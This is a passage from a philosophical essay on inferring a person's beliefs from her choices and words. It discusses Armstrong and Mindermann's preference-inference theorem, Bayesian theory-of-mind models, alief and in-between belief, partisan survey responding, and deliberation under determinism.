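In *Betting against the Zen Monk*, Elliott (2019) defends the link between preference and degree of belief against cases like that of a monk who has beliefs but no preferences. One possible defence uses the philosopher David Lewis's account of belief, which Elliott (2021) sets out in detail in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. For Lewis, a belief is a physical state that typically guides people's choices in a certain way, even if it doesn't do so in a particular individual. The monk believes that a coin is fair if his brain is in the state that makes most people bet on it at even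 odds. On this account he can have beliefs without preferences, but someone who watches only him will still not find out what he believes.

### What if the agent is irrational?

People often choose badly by their own standards, though so far we have let the observer assume otherwise. In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One can always say that they get a special pleasure from cheap groceries. But if every oddity counts as a desire, then utility is whatever part of a person's preferences her beliefs don't explain, and it is trivial that she maximises it.

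Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They treat a person as having a policy, AI researchers' term for the rule by which a machine picks an action in each situation. They divide this policy into a reward function, which gives a number for how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her good sense and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows her whole policy, so he can predict everything she will do and would learn nothing more by watching her.

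Even then, she could want anything. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because one can always define a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. The observer could therefore predict her behaviour perfectly by supposing that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless, that she values each action she takes for its own sake and always picks what she values most, or that she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

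Preferring the simplest account, as a scientist normally would, doesn't rule these accounts out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. These accounts add only a line or two to the policy, which makes them about as simple as any account can be. A sensible account has to include much more, and a full account of a person would have to give the size of each of that person's biases. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

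We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account of an agent from its exact opposite, in which the agent has the reverse of every want and a planner that always works against its wants. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code, so the two accounts are almost equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly accounts are nearly as simple as possible, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that any sensible account is more complex, partly because nobody has found a simple recipe for separating people's wants from their mistakes. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that he cannot get these from observation.

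The paper is about wants, but the planner also has to contain the agent's beliefs, since false beliefs are one reason people fail to get what they want. If an agent's policy doesn't determine her planner, it doesn't determine her beliefs either. Suppose a man walks round a frozen pond. He may want to stay dry and believe the ice is thin, or want to fall in and believe the ice is thick. He may also want to get home quickly and believe the ice is thick, but have a planner that picks the slower route. Watching him at any number of ponds would not rule out any of these explanations.

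### Changing the evidence

One remedy is to keep the prizes the same and change what the agent knows. If the woman comes to prefer the rain ticket to the dry one after looking at the sky, what she saw must have changed her mind about the weather, since the tickets still pay the same.

Suppose she sees clouds that are four times as common before a rainy day as before a dry one. If her credence in rain was 1/2 and money is worth the same to her in either weather, her credence should rise to 4/5, and the rain ticket should then be worth four times as much to her as the dry one. If her credence was 1/3 and money is worth twice as much to her if it rains, her credence should rise to 2/3. The rain ticket is then worth 2 × 2/3 and the dry one 1/3, so the rain ticket is again worth four times as much. The observer learns how strongly the clouds affected her, but he can't tell which credence she started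 with.

Even this depends on assuming that seeing the clouds didn't change what she wants. Lewis made that assumption himself, though Elliott reports that he called it a "dire" over-simplification. Elliott adds that an agent's evidence can't be adjusted as neatly as a list of options. If the woman most wants to go to Rome, an observer has to remove Rome from her options to find out whether she prefers Paris to Wales. News of an airport strike would do that, but it would probably also change her beliefs about getting to Paris.

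Changing the evidence narrows the range of possible beliefs, then, without reducing it to one.

### Working out beliefs and goals together

In everyday life, people infer beliefs and desires at the same time. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this as planning in reverse. A planner uses a goal and a belief to work out what to do, so an observer can work backwards from what someone did to the combinations of goal and belief that would have made it likely.

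Suppose a man comes out of a station looking for lunch. The stall in front of him sells soup. Another stall round the corner sells either pies or curry, but he can't see which. He walks past the soup, looks round the corner, finds pies and goes back to buy soup. Most people would guess that he wanted curry and expected to find it.

To check the guess, we can use an observer who starts with six equally likely combinations of what the man wants most and what he expects round the corner. We assume that the man passes the soup with probability 0.9 if he expects to find his favourite food round the corner, and 0.1 otherwise. We also assume that, once he has seen the pies, he goes back for soup with probability 0.9 if soup is his favourite, 0.1 if pies are, and 0.5 if curry is, since he then has to settle for soup or pies.

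| Wants most | Expects round the corner | Passes the soup | Goes back for soup | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Pies | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Soup | Curry | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Pies | Pies | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Pies | Curry | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Curry | Pies | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Curry | Curry | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

The products add up to 0.78, and dividing each by this total gives the final probabilities. The probability that the man wanted curry and expected to find it has risen from 1/6 to 0.58. The observer can infer from the detour both that his favourite is probably curry (0.64, up from 0.33) and that he probably expected to find it (0.71, up from 0.50), although there was no curry and he never bought any.

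Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tested how well a model of this kind matches human judgement. They showed 100 people animations of a player crossing a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the coloured keys were sometimes hidden in boxes. The player knew what was in the boxes, but the people didn't. In one maze, the player picked up a red key, which was needed only for the circular gem, and then walked past the first box. That gem also required a blue key, so both the people and the model inferred that the player did not believe the box held a blue key.

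The model's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for statements about beliefs. For a simpler model, which assumed that players always move closer to their goal and ignored detours to fetch keys, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.04. This is good evidence that people infer beliefs and goals together from an agent's plans. It doesn't show that they infer them correctly in general, and the player in these mazes never had a false belief.

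The model gives definite answers because it assumes that agents usually take efficient routes to what they want. If we assume the opposite about the man at the station, by swapping 0.9 and 0.1 throughout the table, the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.51, is that he wanted pies and expected curry. On this account, he went round the corner to avoid getting what he wanted, found it there and so went back to the soup. Joint inference removes much of the ambiguity only if the observer already assumes that the man is roughly rational.

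### Charity and the intentional stance

Some philosophers think this assumption is part of ascribing beliefs to anyone. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs and wants together, an approach called holism. He also argued that the interpreter must follow a principle of charity and take the person to be mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. An interpreter who does this with the man at the pond can dismiss the planner that always picks the wrong route.

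Lewis saw that consistency isn't enough to tell an agent's beliefs from his desires. In an example that Elliott works through, two interpretations assign an agent different beliefs and values about three possibilities that never affect what he sees or can do. For instance, a planet he will never hear about might have no life, only microbes, or animals. One interpretation gives these possibilities credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. The other gives them credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both, the credences add up to 0.6 and the average value, weighted by credence, is 7. The two interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour whatever he learns, yet on the second he is certain that the planet has no animals.

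Lewis's answer, the principle of charity, was to choose the interpretation whose attitudes would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life. This rules out being certain about an unseen planet for no reason, along with much of what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. In their terms, the principle is a normative assumption. They doubt that people agree closely enough on what is reasonable for it to select a single interpretation. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

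Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, was less troubled by what remains. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. An observer works out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be well explained and predicted as a roughly rational agent that has it.

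An interpretationist can accept that two accounts sometimes fit equally well and say that there is no further fact about which is right. Lewis said something similar about interpretations that tie for best. The ambiguity remains, but on this view it is harmless. The view is easier to accept for the unseen planet than for the woman with the two tickets. It implies that if her bets are all the evidence, there is no fact about whether her credence in rain is 1/3 or 1/2. She would probably disagree, since she knows that she doesn't expect rain and that she would need the money for a taxi. Dennett could reply that her saying so is more behaviour, which a good interpretation also has to predict.

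## When words and deeds disagree, which shows the belief?

People usually act in line with what they say. Most people who say the ice is thin, for example, stay off it. But a person can sincerely say something and still act as if it were false. Philosophers disagree about what such a person believes, and they often argue from two examples.

The first is a visitor to a glass walkway at the Grand Canyon. The walkway extends 70 feet beyond the edge, close to a mile above the Colorado River, and rests on a million pounds of steel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribe's canyon Skywalk opens one deep divide*. The visitor knows how strong it is, says that it will hold her and has paid to go on it. When she reaches the glass, she trembles and grips the rail. The Christian Science Monitor's *At Grand Canyon skywalk, controversial twist on eco-tourism* reports that most people seemed tentative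 where the floor turned to glass, and many admitted to vertigo on their first steps.

The second is Juliet, an imaginary philosophy professor in Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. She has studied the evidence on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and defends it with conviction. Yet her black students never look bright to her on the first day of term. A good comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white student, and her bias affects the marks she gives. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence of intelligence from black applicants than from white ones. She may know all this about herself and try to correct it.

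Neither woman is lying. The friend at the pond might suppose that the speaker never meant what he said, but an observer can't explain this mismatch that way.

### Taking the conduct as the belief

One answer is that Juliet believes what her conduct suggests. The philosopher David Hunter held in 2009 that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would serve one's goals if it were true. On this view, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, although she judges this to be false. Hunter calls such a belief "alienated" and compares it to a smoker's unwanted desire for a cigarette.

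This answer is useful to people who have to deal with Juliet. A black student deciding whether to take her course wants to know how she will mark essays, and what she says in debates is a poor guide to that. Schwitzgebel rejects Hunter's view, but says that if he had to choose between the two beliefs, he would lean towards ascribing the racist one to her.

The view is harder to apply to the visitor, because she trembles but still walks out over the canyon. If the scenery is worth as much to her as a safe crossing was to the woman at the deep pond, and a fatal fall would be as bad, she should step onto the glass only if her credence that it will hold is above about 0.9999. Her choice is therefore strong evidence that she trusts the walkway, and only her trembling suggests that she doesn't.

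If we discount trembling as evidence of belief because it is involuntary, we must also discount Juliet's surprise at a good comment. The case for saying that Juliet has a racist belief then has to rest on her marking and hiring, where she sometimes makes a deliberate effort to be fair.

Schwitzgebel also points out that it would be odd for Juliet to say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but that belief is false." It sounds almost like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is", a sentence the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. Perhaps people should learn to talk like this, but Schwitzgebel thinks the oddity shows that Hunter has left out part of believing, including which side a person would take in an argument and how she weighs the evidence when she stops to think.

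### Gendler's alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler gives the opposite answer, that both women believe what they say. In 2008 she introduced the term "alief" for the state behind the behaviour that conflicts with their words. An alief is an automatic or habitual response that combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an impulse to act. On the walkway, the sight of the drop brings fear and an urge to get off. The visitor believes that she is safe but has an alief that she is in danger. Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent but has racist aliefs.

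Gendler's main argument is that beliefs are supposed to track the truth, so they should change when the evidence changes. The visitor's opinion of the walkway passes this test, because an engineer's report of a crack would change it at once. Her trembling seems to fail it, since she still shakes after accepting all the evidence that she is safe.

Aaron Zimmerman reached a similar view by considering how people criticise one another's beliefs. In his example, a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to the spot where the bin used to be. It would be silly to call him ignorant or argue with him about where the bin is, because he knows it has moved.

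Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence more than Gendler allows, and considered judgements less. When he starts using a different car park, he soon sets off in the new direction on leaving the office, sometimes without thinking. He suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it began to appear, because the belief is tied to their politics. Even on the walkway, fear can fade with experience. The Christian Science Monitor reports that some visitors jump up and down on the glass once they feel comfortable. They may have learned from the glass holding, or they may only have got used to it.

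Schwitzgebel also cites a 2009 study in which Ashby Plant and colleagues reported that bias against black people fell sharply during Barack Obama's presidential campaign. They used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair faces or words with good and bad things. The study isn't strong support for his point, because Schmidt and Nosek found in 2010, using a far larger sample, that scores on such tests had barely changed over the same period. Their finding fits Gendler's picture of stubborn associations better.

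Alief explains the visitor well, because her trembling involves little thought and leaves her decision to walk out unchanged. It explains Juliet less well, because she reads an essay, considers it and concludes that it deserves a B. That is a judgement about evidence, even if bias affects it. If her marking comes from alief, then much other careful work might too, and alief becomes hard to distinguish from belief.

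### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel himself thinks Juliet neither fully believes in equality nor fails to believe in it. Like Ryle, he takes a belief to involve many dispositions. Someone can have some of them and lack others, just as his computer is stable except after a print job. There is no good one-word answer to whether the computer is stable, although "yes" will do for a child who wants to play a game on it. Similarly, if the question is whether Juliet believes in equality, "yes" is a fair answer for someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate, and "no" is a fair answer for the student choosing a course.

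Not every missing disposition counts against a belief. Ryle's skater may believe the ice is thin but keep quiet because he would enjoy seeing the others fall in. Schwitzgebel accepts such excuses but says they must have a limit, since with enough of them one could credit anybody with any belief.

Someone can be between belief and disbelief without having a credence of 0.5. A professor who was unsure about equality would hesitate in debates, but Juliet argues without hesitation and then marks down her black students. If a researcher offered her bets on the general question and on particular students' abilities, the two sets of prices might suggest quite different beliefs, and no single credence would describe her.

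The visitor is much closer to full belief. She says the glass will hold, reasons from that and stakes her life on it. She lacks only the calm that usually comes with believing one is safe.

A critic might object that "in between" only redescribes the problem. Schwitzgebel accepts that his case rests partly on which use of the word "belief" serves people best. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* argues for a demanding use, on which a person doesn't fully believe something unless she generally lives accordingly, partly because this encourages people to examine themselves. If sincerely saying "all races are equally intelligent" were enough for believing it, Juliet could be satisfied with her beliefs without looking at the marks she gives.

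His opponents are often called intellectualists, because they tie belief to speech and conscious judgement. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne says one reason people find intellectualism attractive is that they think beliefs are intelligent states, and that only speech and conscious thinking are sophisticated enough to count as intelligent. He rejects intellectualism, and everyday skill gives some reason to agree with him. Schwitzgebel, for example, mentions logic teachers who spot a fallacy in a student's homework at a glance, without working through the argument.

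### Two sets of beliefs in one person

Andy Egan, responding to Gendler, suggested that a person's beliefs may be divided into separate sets, each guiding some of her behaviour. David Lewis had already given an example from his own life, when he thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he didn't notice because he had never considered them together.

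Divided belief accounts well for another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises that he needs another route, yet he drives towards the bridge on each of the next two mornings. It is natural to say that Ben has the right belief but isn't using it when he drives. The conflict ends as soon as he sees the bridge and remembers the email.

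For the visitor and Juliet, bringing the beliefs together doesn't end the conflict. The visitor can recite the weight of the steel while she trembles. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Juliet could agree with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality while undervaluing the essay as she marks it. Simultaneous conflict is also a difficulty for Darrell Rowbottom's suggestion that in some such cases a person's degree of belief changes with her situation. Schwitzgebel asks him what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither her students nor equality.

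A defender of divided belief can say that the two sets belong to different kinds of thinking. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a version in which an unconscious, biased belief guides a person's unreflective behaviour, and a conscious, unbiased one guides what she plans. This fits psychological theories that distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, reflective thinking. It is also very close to Gendler's view, and the main difference is that it calls the automatic state a belief. That difference matters to an observer because Juliet's marking reveals something she believes if Egan is right, but not if Gendler is.

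Schwitzgebel doubts that it helps to say Juliet believes both that the races are equal and that they are not. To make sense of this claim, we have to add that she acts as an egalitarian in some ways and not in others, and he thinks this explanation is complete without attributing the two beliefs to her.

### Acting on what one does not believe

People also deliberately act on propositions they don't believe. A defence lawyer may think her client guilty and still build her case on his innocence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen said that such a person accepts the proposition without believing it. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Cohen thought that people can decide what to accept but not what to believe, because belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and people can't produce that feeling at will.

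Michael Bratman added that a person can reasonably accept something in one situation and not in another. In one of his examples, a man deciding whether to start a building project has a range of cost estimates for each part of the work. To be safe, he takes it for granted that every part will cost the most it could. If a friend offered him a bet on the final cost, he would use his real expectations instead.

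So a deliberate action can be a poor guide to belief, just as an automatic one can. Juliet might decide to assume, whenever she sits on a hiring committee, that her first impression of each black applicant is too low. Her decisions would become fairer, but the applicants would seem no cleverer to her. An observer who watched only the committee would misjudge her. Bratman's bet suggests watching the same person when her purposes are different, because if she believes something, it should guide her in all of them.

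The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen applies a similar test to religion. He argued in 2014 that many religious convictions are not ordinary factual beliefs, such as the belief that the floor is solid. People rely on that belief at home, at work and in church, and drop it if the floor gives way. These religious convictions, he argues, guide people mainly in religious settings and survive evidence that would end a factual belief. He calls this attitude "religious credence", but does not use "credence" to mean a degree of belief.

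Van Leeuwen takes some of his evidence from a 2010 study of online charity auctions, in which Deepak Malhotra found that religious people responded more than others to an appeal to keep bidding, but only on Sundays. This fits Van Leeuwen's view, but it also fits the simpler explanation that religious people have the same factual belief all week and are reminded of it on Sundays, just as someone who believes that exercise is good for her may act on it mostly after seeing her doctor.

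### Money after the end of the world

Members of a Christian group in the United States expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) used this prophecy to test whether religious people act on their convictions when money is at stake. Shortly before the date, they asked members to choose between $5 straight away and larger sums, up to $500, payable four weeks later, after the predicted end.

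Suppose a member has a credence of p that she will still be around to spend the money. If we ignore impatience, $500 later is worth 500p to her, so she should prefer the $5 only if p is below 0.01, and even a member who was 95 percent sure of the prophecy should wait.

Almost all the followers took the $5. A comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who expected the world to end but not on that date, were generally willing to wait for a payment much smaller than $500. The Adventists had the same reason to doubt that the researchers would pay, so that doubt alone is unlikely to explain the followers' choice.

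Augenblick and colleagues also asked whether people hold religious beliefs partly because they benefit from holding them. They call this a demand for beliefs, following Blaise Pascal's argument that faith is a good bet because it requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. If the followers had wanted the belief only while it meant giving up little money, some should have abandoned it as the later payment rose. But the size of the payment made little difference, and the researchers concluded that the beliefs were sincere and extreme.

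These followers' words and choices agreed, so the experiment doesn't help decide between Hunter and Gendler. It does count against applying Van Leeuwen's view to everyone, because the followers relied on the prophecy in an ordinary decision about cash. He can reply that his claim covers much religious conviction, not all of it, and that a small group that predicts a specific date is hardly typical of churchgoers.

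Loyalty could also explain the choices. A follower who asked for the later payment would have admitted to herself and to a stranger that she had doubts. She might have given up $500 to avoid that, much as a football fan might refuse to bet against his team. The offer can't distinguish certainty from loyalty worth more than $495 to her, though a much larger sum might.

### Partisans paid to be right

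Political surveys raise the opposite suspicion, that people say things they don't believe. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked whether the two sides really disagree about such facts or are just answering to praise their own party and criticise the other, which researchers call expressive responding or cheerleading.

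In two experiments, Bullock and colleagues asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions like these and offered some participants small payments for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for saying "I don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

If a person's answer changes when a mistake costs money, the unpaid answer may have been insincere. That would support the old advice to trust what people do with their money over what they say. But the payment could also have made them think harder, or led them to guess which answer the researchers would mark as correct. The people who took the money for "don't know" may have had no belief to hide. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) also notes that people construct some survey answers on the spot.

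Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, found a way to rule out ignorance. On the Sunday and Monday after Donald Trump's first inauguration, they surveyed 1,388 American adults about two photographs of inauguration crowds. The photograph of Barack Obama's 2009 crowd plainly showed more people, but Trump's press secretary had just claimed that Trump's audience was the largest ever. They asked half the people which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half only which photograph had more people.

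| Group | Matched the photographs wrongly | Said the smaller crowd was larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | 41% | 15% |
| Clinton voters | 8% | 2% |
| Non-voters | 21% | 3% |

Many of the wrong answers to the first question were probably honest guesses, since a fifth of the non-voters also got it wrong. The second question required no knowledge of politics. If 3 percent is roughly the rate of careless answers, about 12 percent of Trump voters knowingly gave a false answer. Some may have been joking or trying to annoy the researchers, but even then they weren't reporting what they believed.

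In the same figures, 85 percent of Trump voters gave the correct answer, although it embarrassed their side. The study therefore establishes that some people misreport their beliefs, but not that most do. Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years later, registering their plan in advance, and found the same effect, but smaller.

Whether people are cheerleading seems to depend on the question. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the claim that Joe Biden won the 2020 election by fraud and found that people who confidently believed it mostly kept believing it. They concluded that people believe this claim more sincerely than the other political falsehoods researchers have measured.

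When researchers pay for correct answers, people can look them up. Matthew Graham addressed this problem in a newer experiment by asking about figures that the government had not yet published. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that he asked more than 2,800 American adults in April and May 2025 to predict growth, unemployment and inflation, and offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans' predictions were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without the offer and 0.38 with it. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the answers vary.) The difference between the two gaps could easily have been due to chance.

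The people who could win $2 took longer over the questions and looked up more information, so they cared about the money, but they still disagreed. This suggests that most of them meant what they said, although it can't rule out a little cheerleading. Graham told Dolan that about 40 percent of the published estimates in this field show no clear effect. Across all the estimates, the gap seems to shrink on average by closer to a quarter than the half or more that Bullock and colleagues found.

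Malka and Adelman report in *Expressive Survey Responding* that some scholars have welcomed the evidence of cheerleading as good news for democracy, because people who misreport what they believe can still act on the truth. Surveys alone can't support that inference, because a man who knows that one crowd was smaller than another may still vote, donate and argue just as he would if he sincerely believed it was larger.

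### Players who do not follow their own forecasts

A person's stated beliefs and her choices can also disagree when she has no party to support and can earn money from each. In 2008, the economists Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker published an experiment in which people played 14 simple games against an opponent. In each game, each player had three possible moves, and their earnings depended on what both players chose. The players also estimated how likely each of their opponent's moves was, and a scoring rule rewarded accuracy.

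The researchers could then work out which move would earn each player the most on average if her own forecast was right. Players failed to choose that move in almost half the games. Someone who moved at random would choose it a third of the time, so the players did only somewhat better than chance.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people saw the games differently in the two tasks, thinking more about what their opponent stood to gain when they forecast the opponent's move than when they chose their own. If so, a player may have formed one expectation when asked to forecast and relied on another, or on none, when she moved. It would then be a mistake to ask whether her forecast or her move shows her real belief. This is closer to Egan's or Rowbottom's view than to the view that conduct always shows what a person believes.

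The mismatch also has more mundane explanations. A player may dislike risk, or want her opponent to earn something, and so prefer a move that pays her less on average. Or she may have got the arithmetic wrong. Pedro Rey-Biel found in 2009 that players in easier games chose the move that fitted their forecasts about two thirds of the time, which suggests that the difficulty of the games explains part of the mismatch.

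Stated beliefs may be inaccurate as well. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson (2022) tested a popular scoring rule that pays people in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, so that a dislike of risk shouldn't affect their reports. They told participants the actual probability of an event, so an honest report would match it. When participants had full information about how the rule would pay them, more than 40 percent of reports were false, and only about 15 percent of participants told the truth every time. Most of the false reports were too close to one half. Participants reported most truthfully when the researchers left out the payment figures.

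Many participants seem to have misunderstood the incentive and thought that a report nearer the middle was safer. A reward for honesty can therefore make reports less honest, even when its mathematics is correct. Such misreporting may explain some of the mismatch between reports and moves in the games, though probably not all of it. Suppose a player thinks her opponent will move left with probability 0.8 but reports 0.6. Her move will appear to contradict her report only if her best move changes between those two probabilities.

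### Monks who deny a lasting self

Schwitzgebel's examples include Kaipeng, who is convinced by the Stoics that death is not bad but still trembles on the battlefield. In 2018, Shaun Nichols and three colleagues published a study of real people in a similar position. Buddhists traditionally deny that a person has a self that lasts through time, and many Buddhist writers say that grasping this should make death less frightening. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who was not a Buddhist, said he found a similar conclusion consoling.

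Nichols and his colleagues questioned Tibetan monks, lay Buddhists from Tibet and Bhutan, Hindus and Westerners about the self and about death. The monks denied the continuity of the self more strongly than anyone else. The researchers expected the monks to be the least afraid of death, but the monks were significantly more afraid than any other group. The monks were also the least willing to let another person have a medicine that could prolong either their own life or that person's.

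On Hunter's view, the monks believe in a lasting self. Gendler could say that they don't, and that their fear is an alief like the visitor's. Their answers about the medicine are harder to explain this way, because people usually think before answering such a question. Schwitzgebel would presumably place the monks between believing the doctrine and not believing it, because they sincerely argue for it but have not absorbed it into the rest of their lives. Buddhist teachers commonly hold that the sense of being a lasting self survives long after a person has accepted the arguments against it, and that it takes years of meditation to remove.

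The study is weaker evidence about conduct than it seems. The monks reported their fear on a questionnaire, and the medicine was imaginary, so the study compared one set of statements with another. Monks may also think about death more than other people, or be more willing to admit that it frightens them.

Even if the monks' fear of death is real, it shows a belief in a lasting self only if fearing death makes no sense without that belief. A monk could deny this and say he fears the pain of dying or the end of his work. He could also agree that his fear makes no sense but say he feels it anyway, like the visitor who trembles on glass she trusts to hold her.

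## Must anyone who makes a decision believe that she is free?

The woman who denies free will and orders the fish raises the same question as the frightened monk: does her conduct make sense without the belief she denies? Philosophers who answer no often start from Kant. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, quotes Kant's 1785 claim that the will of a rational being "cannot be a will of its own except under the idea of freedom".

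Kant was describing how someone has to regard her own reasoning while reasoning. If the woman thinks "the fish is fresh, so I'll have it", she treats its freshness as her reason. If she thought a drug in her water had produced this conclusion, and would have done so however stale the fish was, she could no longer treat the conclusion as her own judgement.

This claim is weaker than it may seem. Kant held that every event in nature, including human action, has a cause that determines it, and he did not offer the idea of freedom as evidence against this. He argued that moral laws apply to a being that can act only under the idea of freedom just as if someone had proved it free, so he did not have to prove it. Acting under the idea of freedom could therefore be a form of acceptance, like a lawyer's working assumption that her client is innocent. Some commentators read Kant as saying that people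 must take their own practical thinking to be undetermined, and several later philosophers have defended that stronger claim themselves.

### Van Inwagen's argument

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen made the claim about belief explicit in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). In numbered steps, his argument against the determinist runs as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to do A or B believes that she can do A and that she can do B.
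2. A determinist believes that the past and the laws of nature already fix which of the two she will do.
3. She also believes that if they fix this, she cannot do the other.
4. So a determinist who deliberates believes that she can do each of the two, and also that there is one she cannot do.
5. These beliefs cannot all be true.

Van Inwagen concluded that, since everyone deliberates, anyone who rejects free will condemns herself to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency". The woman's companion would add that one of the woman's inconsistent beliefs is that she is free, and that she revealed it by hesitating over the menu.

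Step 3 is not part of determinism. Many determinists think a person can do something as long as she would do it if she chose to, and this may be true even of an act she is certain not to choose. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that such a determinist has consistent beliefs, even if she is wrong about what "can" means. He therefore directs the argument at people who think they never have a real alternative. I'll assume the woman in the restaurant is one of them, because otherwise the argument doesn't affect her.

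Van Inwagen supports the first step with a thought experiment. A man is in a room with two doors. He believes one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he doesn't know which is which. He can deliberate about which handle to try first, but it seems he can't deliberate about which door to leave by. Richard Taylor had earlier described a soldier who hasn't read the order his officers have posted about carrying arms, but knows it is there and that they will enforce it. The soldier can wonder whether he will be armed today, but he can't deliberate about it.

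Van Inwagen's explanation is that the man in the room doesn't believe he can leave by each door. If that is right, determinists face the same problem in every decision, because they think that all but one of their options are closed and don't know which one is open.

In John Searle's example, a diner tells the waiter that he is a determinist and will just wait and see what he orders. This won't work, because he will get no food until he makes up his mind. Searle adds that if the diner refuses to choose, he can make sense of his refusal only as another free choice.

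### Three things she might believe

When the companion says that the woman believes she is free, he could mean any of three beliefs:

- (a) I do not yet know what I shall do.
- (b) My deliberation will settle it.
- (c) Nothing already settles it.

Determinism conflicts only with (c). The woman can believe (a) because she knows far too little about the past and the laws of nature to work out her own order. She can also believe (b), because if the past fixes her order, it does so partly by fixing how she weighs the soup against the fish. Similarly, pushing over the first in a row of dominoes settles that the last will fall, but so does the fall of the domino just before it.

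Searle's diner is wrong about (b). He treats his order as something that will happen to him whether or not he thinks about it. That is fatalism, which doesn't follow from determinism. Searle is right that waiting to see can't replace deciding, but a determinist can agree. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré suggested that people who doubt free will might come to think of making up their minds as becoming aware of an intention they already have. Chevarie-Cossette replies that often there is no intention yet, so the person has to form one.

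The man in the room and the soldier are harder to interpret, because each of them lacks both (b) and (c).

| Person | Believes (a) | Believes (b) | Believes (c) | Can deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in undetermined choice, with a menu | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Man choosing which door to leave by | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
| Soldier wondering whether he will carry arms | Yes | No | No | Apparently not |
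| Determinist with a menu | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |

The first three rows fit equally well with the view that deliberation requires (c) and the view that it requires only (a) and (b). Only the determinist's case in the table could decide between them, but the views differ on her case.

### Openness relative to what she believes

Tomis Kapitan proposed an account of deliberation that does not require (c). In his view, a person takes an option to be open if she presumes both that she would take it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she believes implies that she will take it or that she won't. The second condition makes the option epistemically open to her, meaning that nothing she believes rules out taking it.

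In Kapitan's example, Nadia goes into an ice-cream shop. Chocolate gives her a rash and she dislikes the taste, so she believes something will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not open to her, although she would eat it if she chose to. That leaves 32 flavours. Suppose an astrologer has convinced her that the stars have already ruled out one of these, without saying which. If deliberation required her to believe that nothing had ruled out any of the flavours she was considering, she would have to go without ice cream. Kapitan thinks this is unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour she enjoys only by thinking about it. She would have the same reasons to think if she became a full determinist and believed that something had already fixed her choice of a single flavour.

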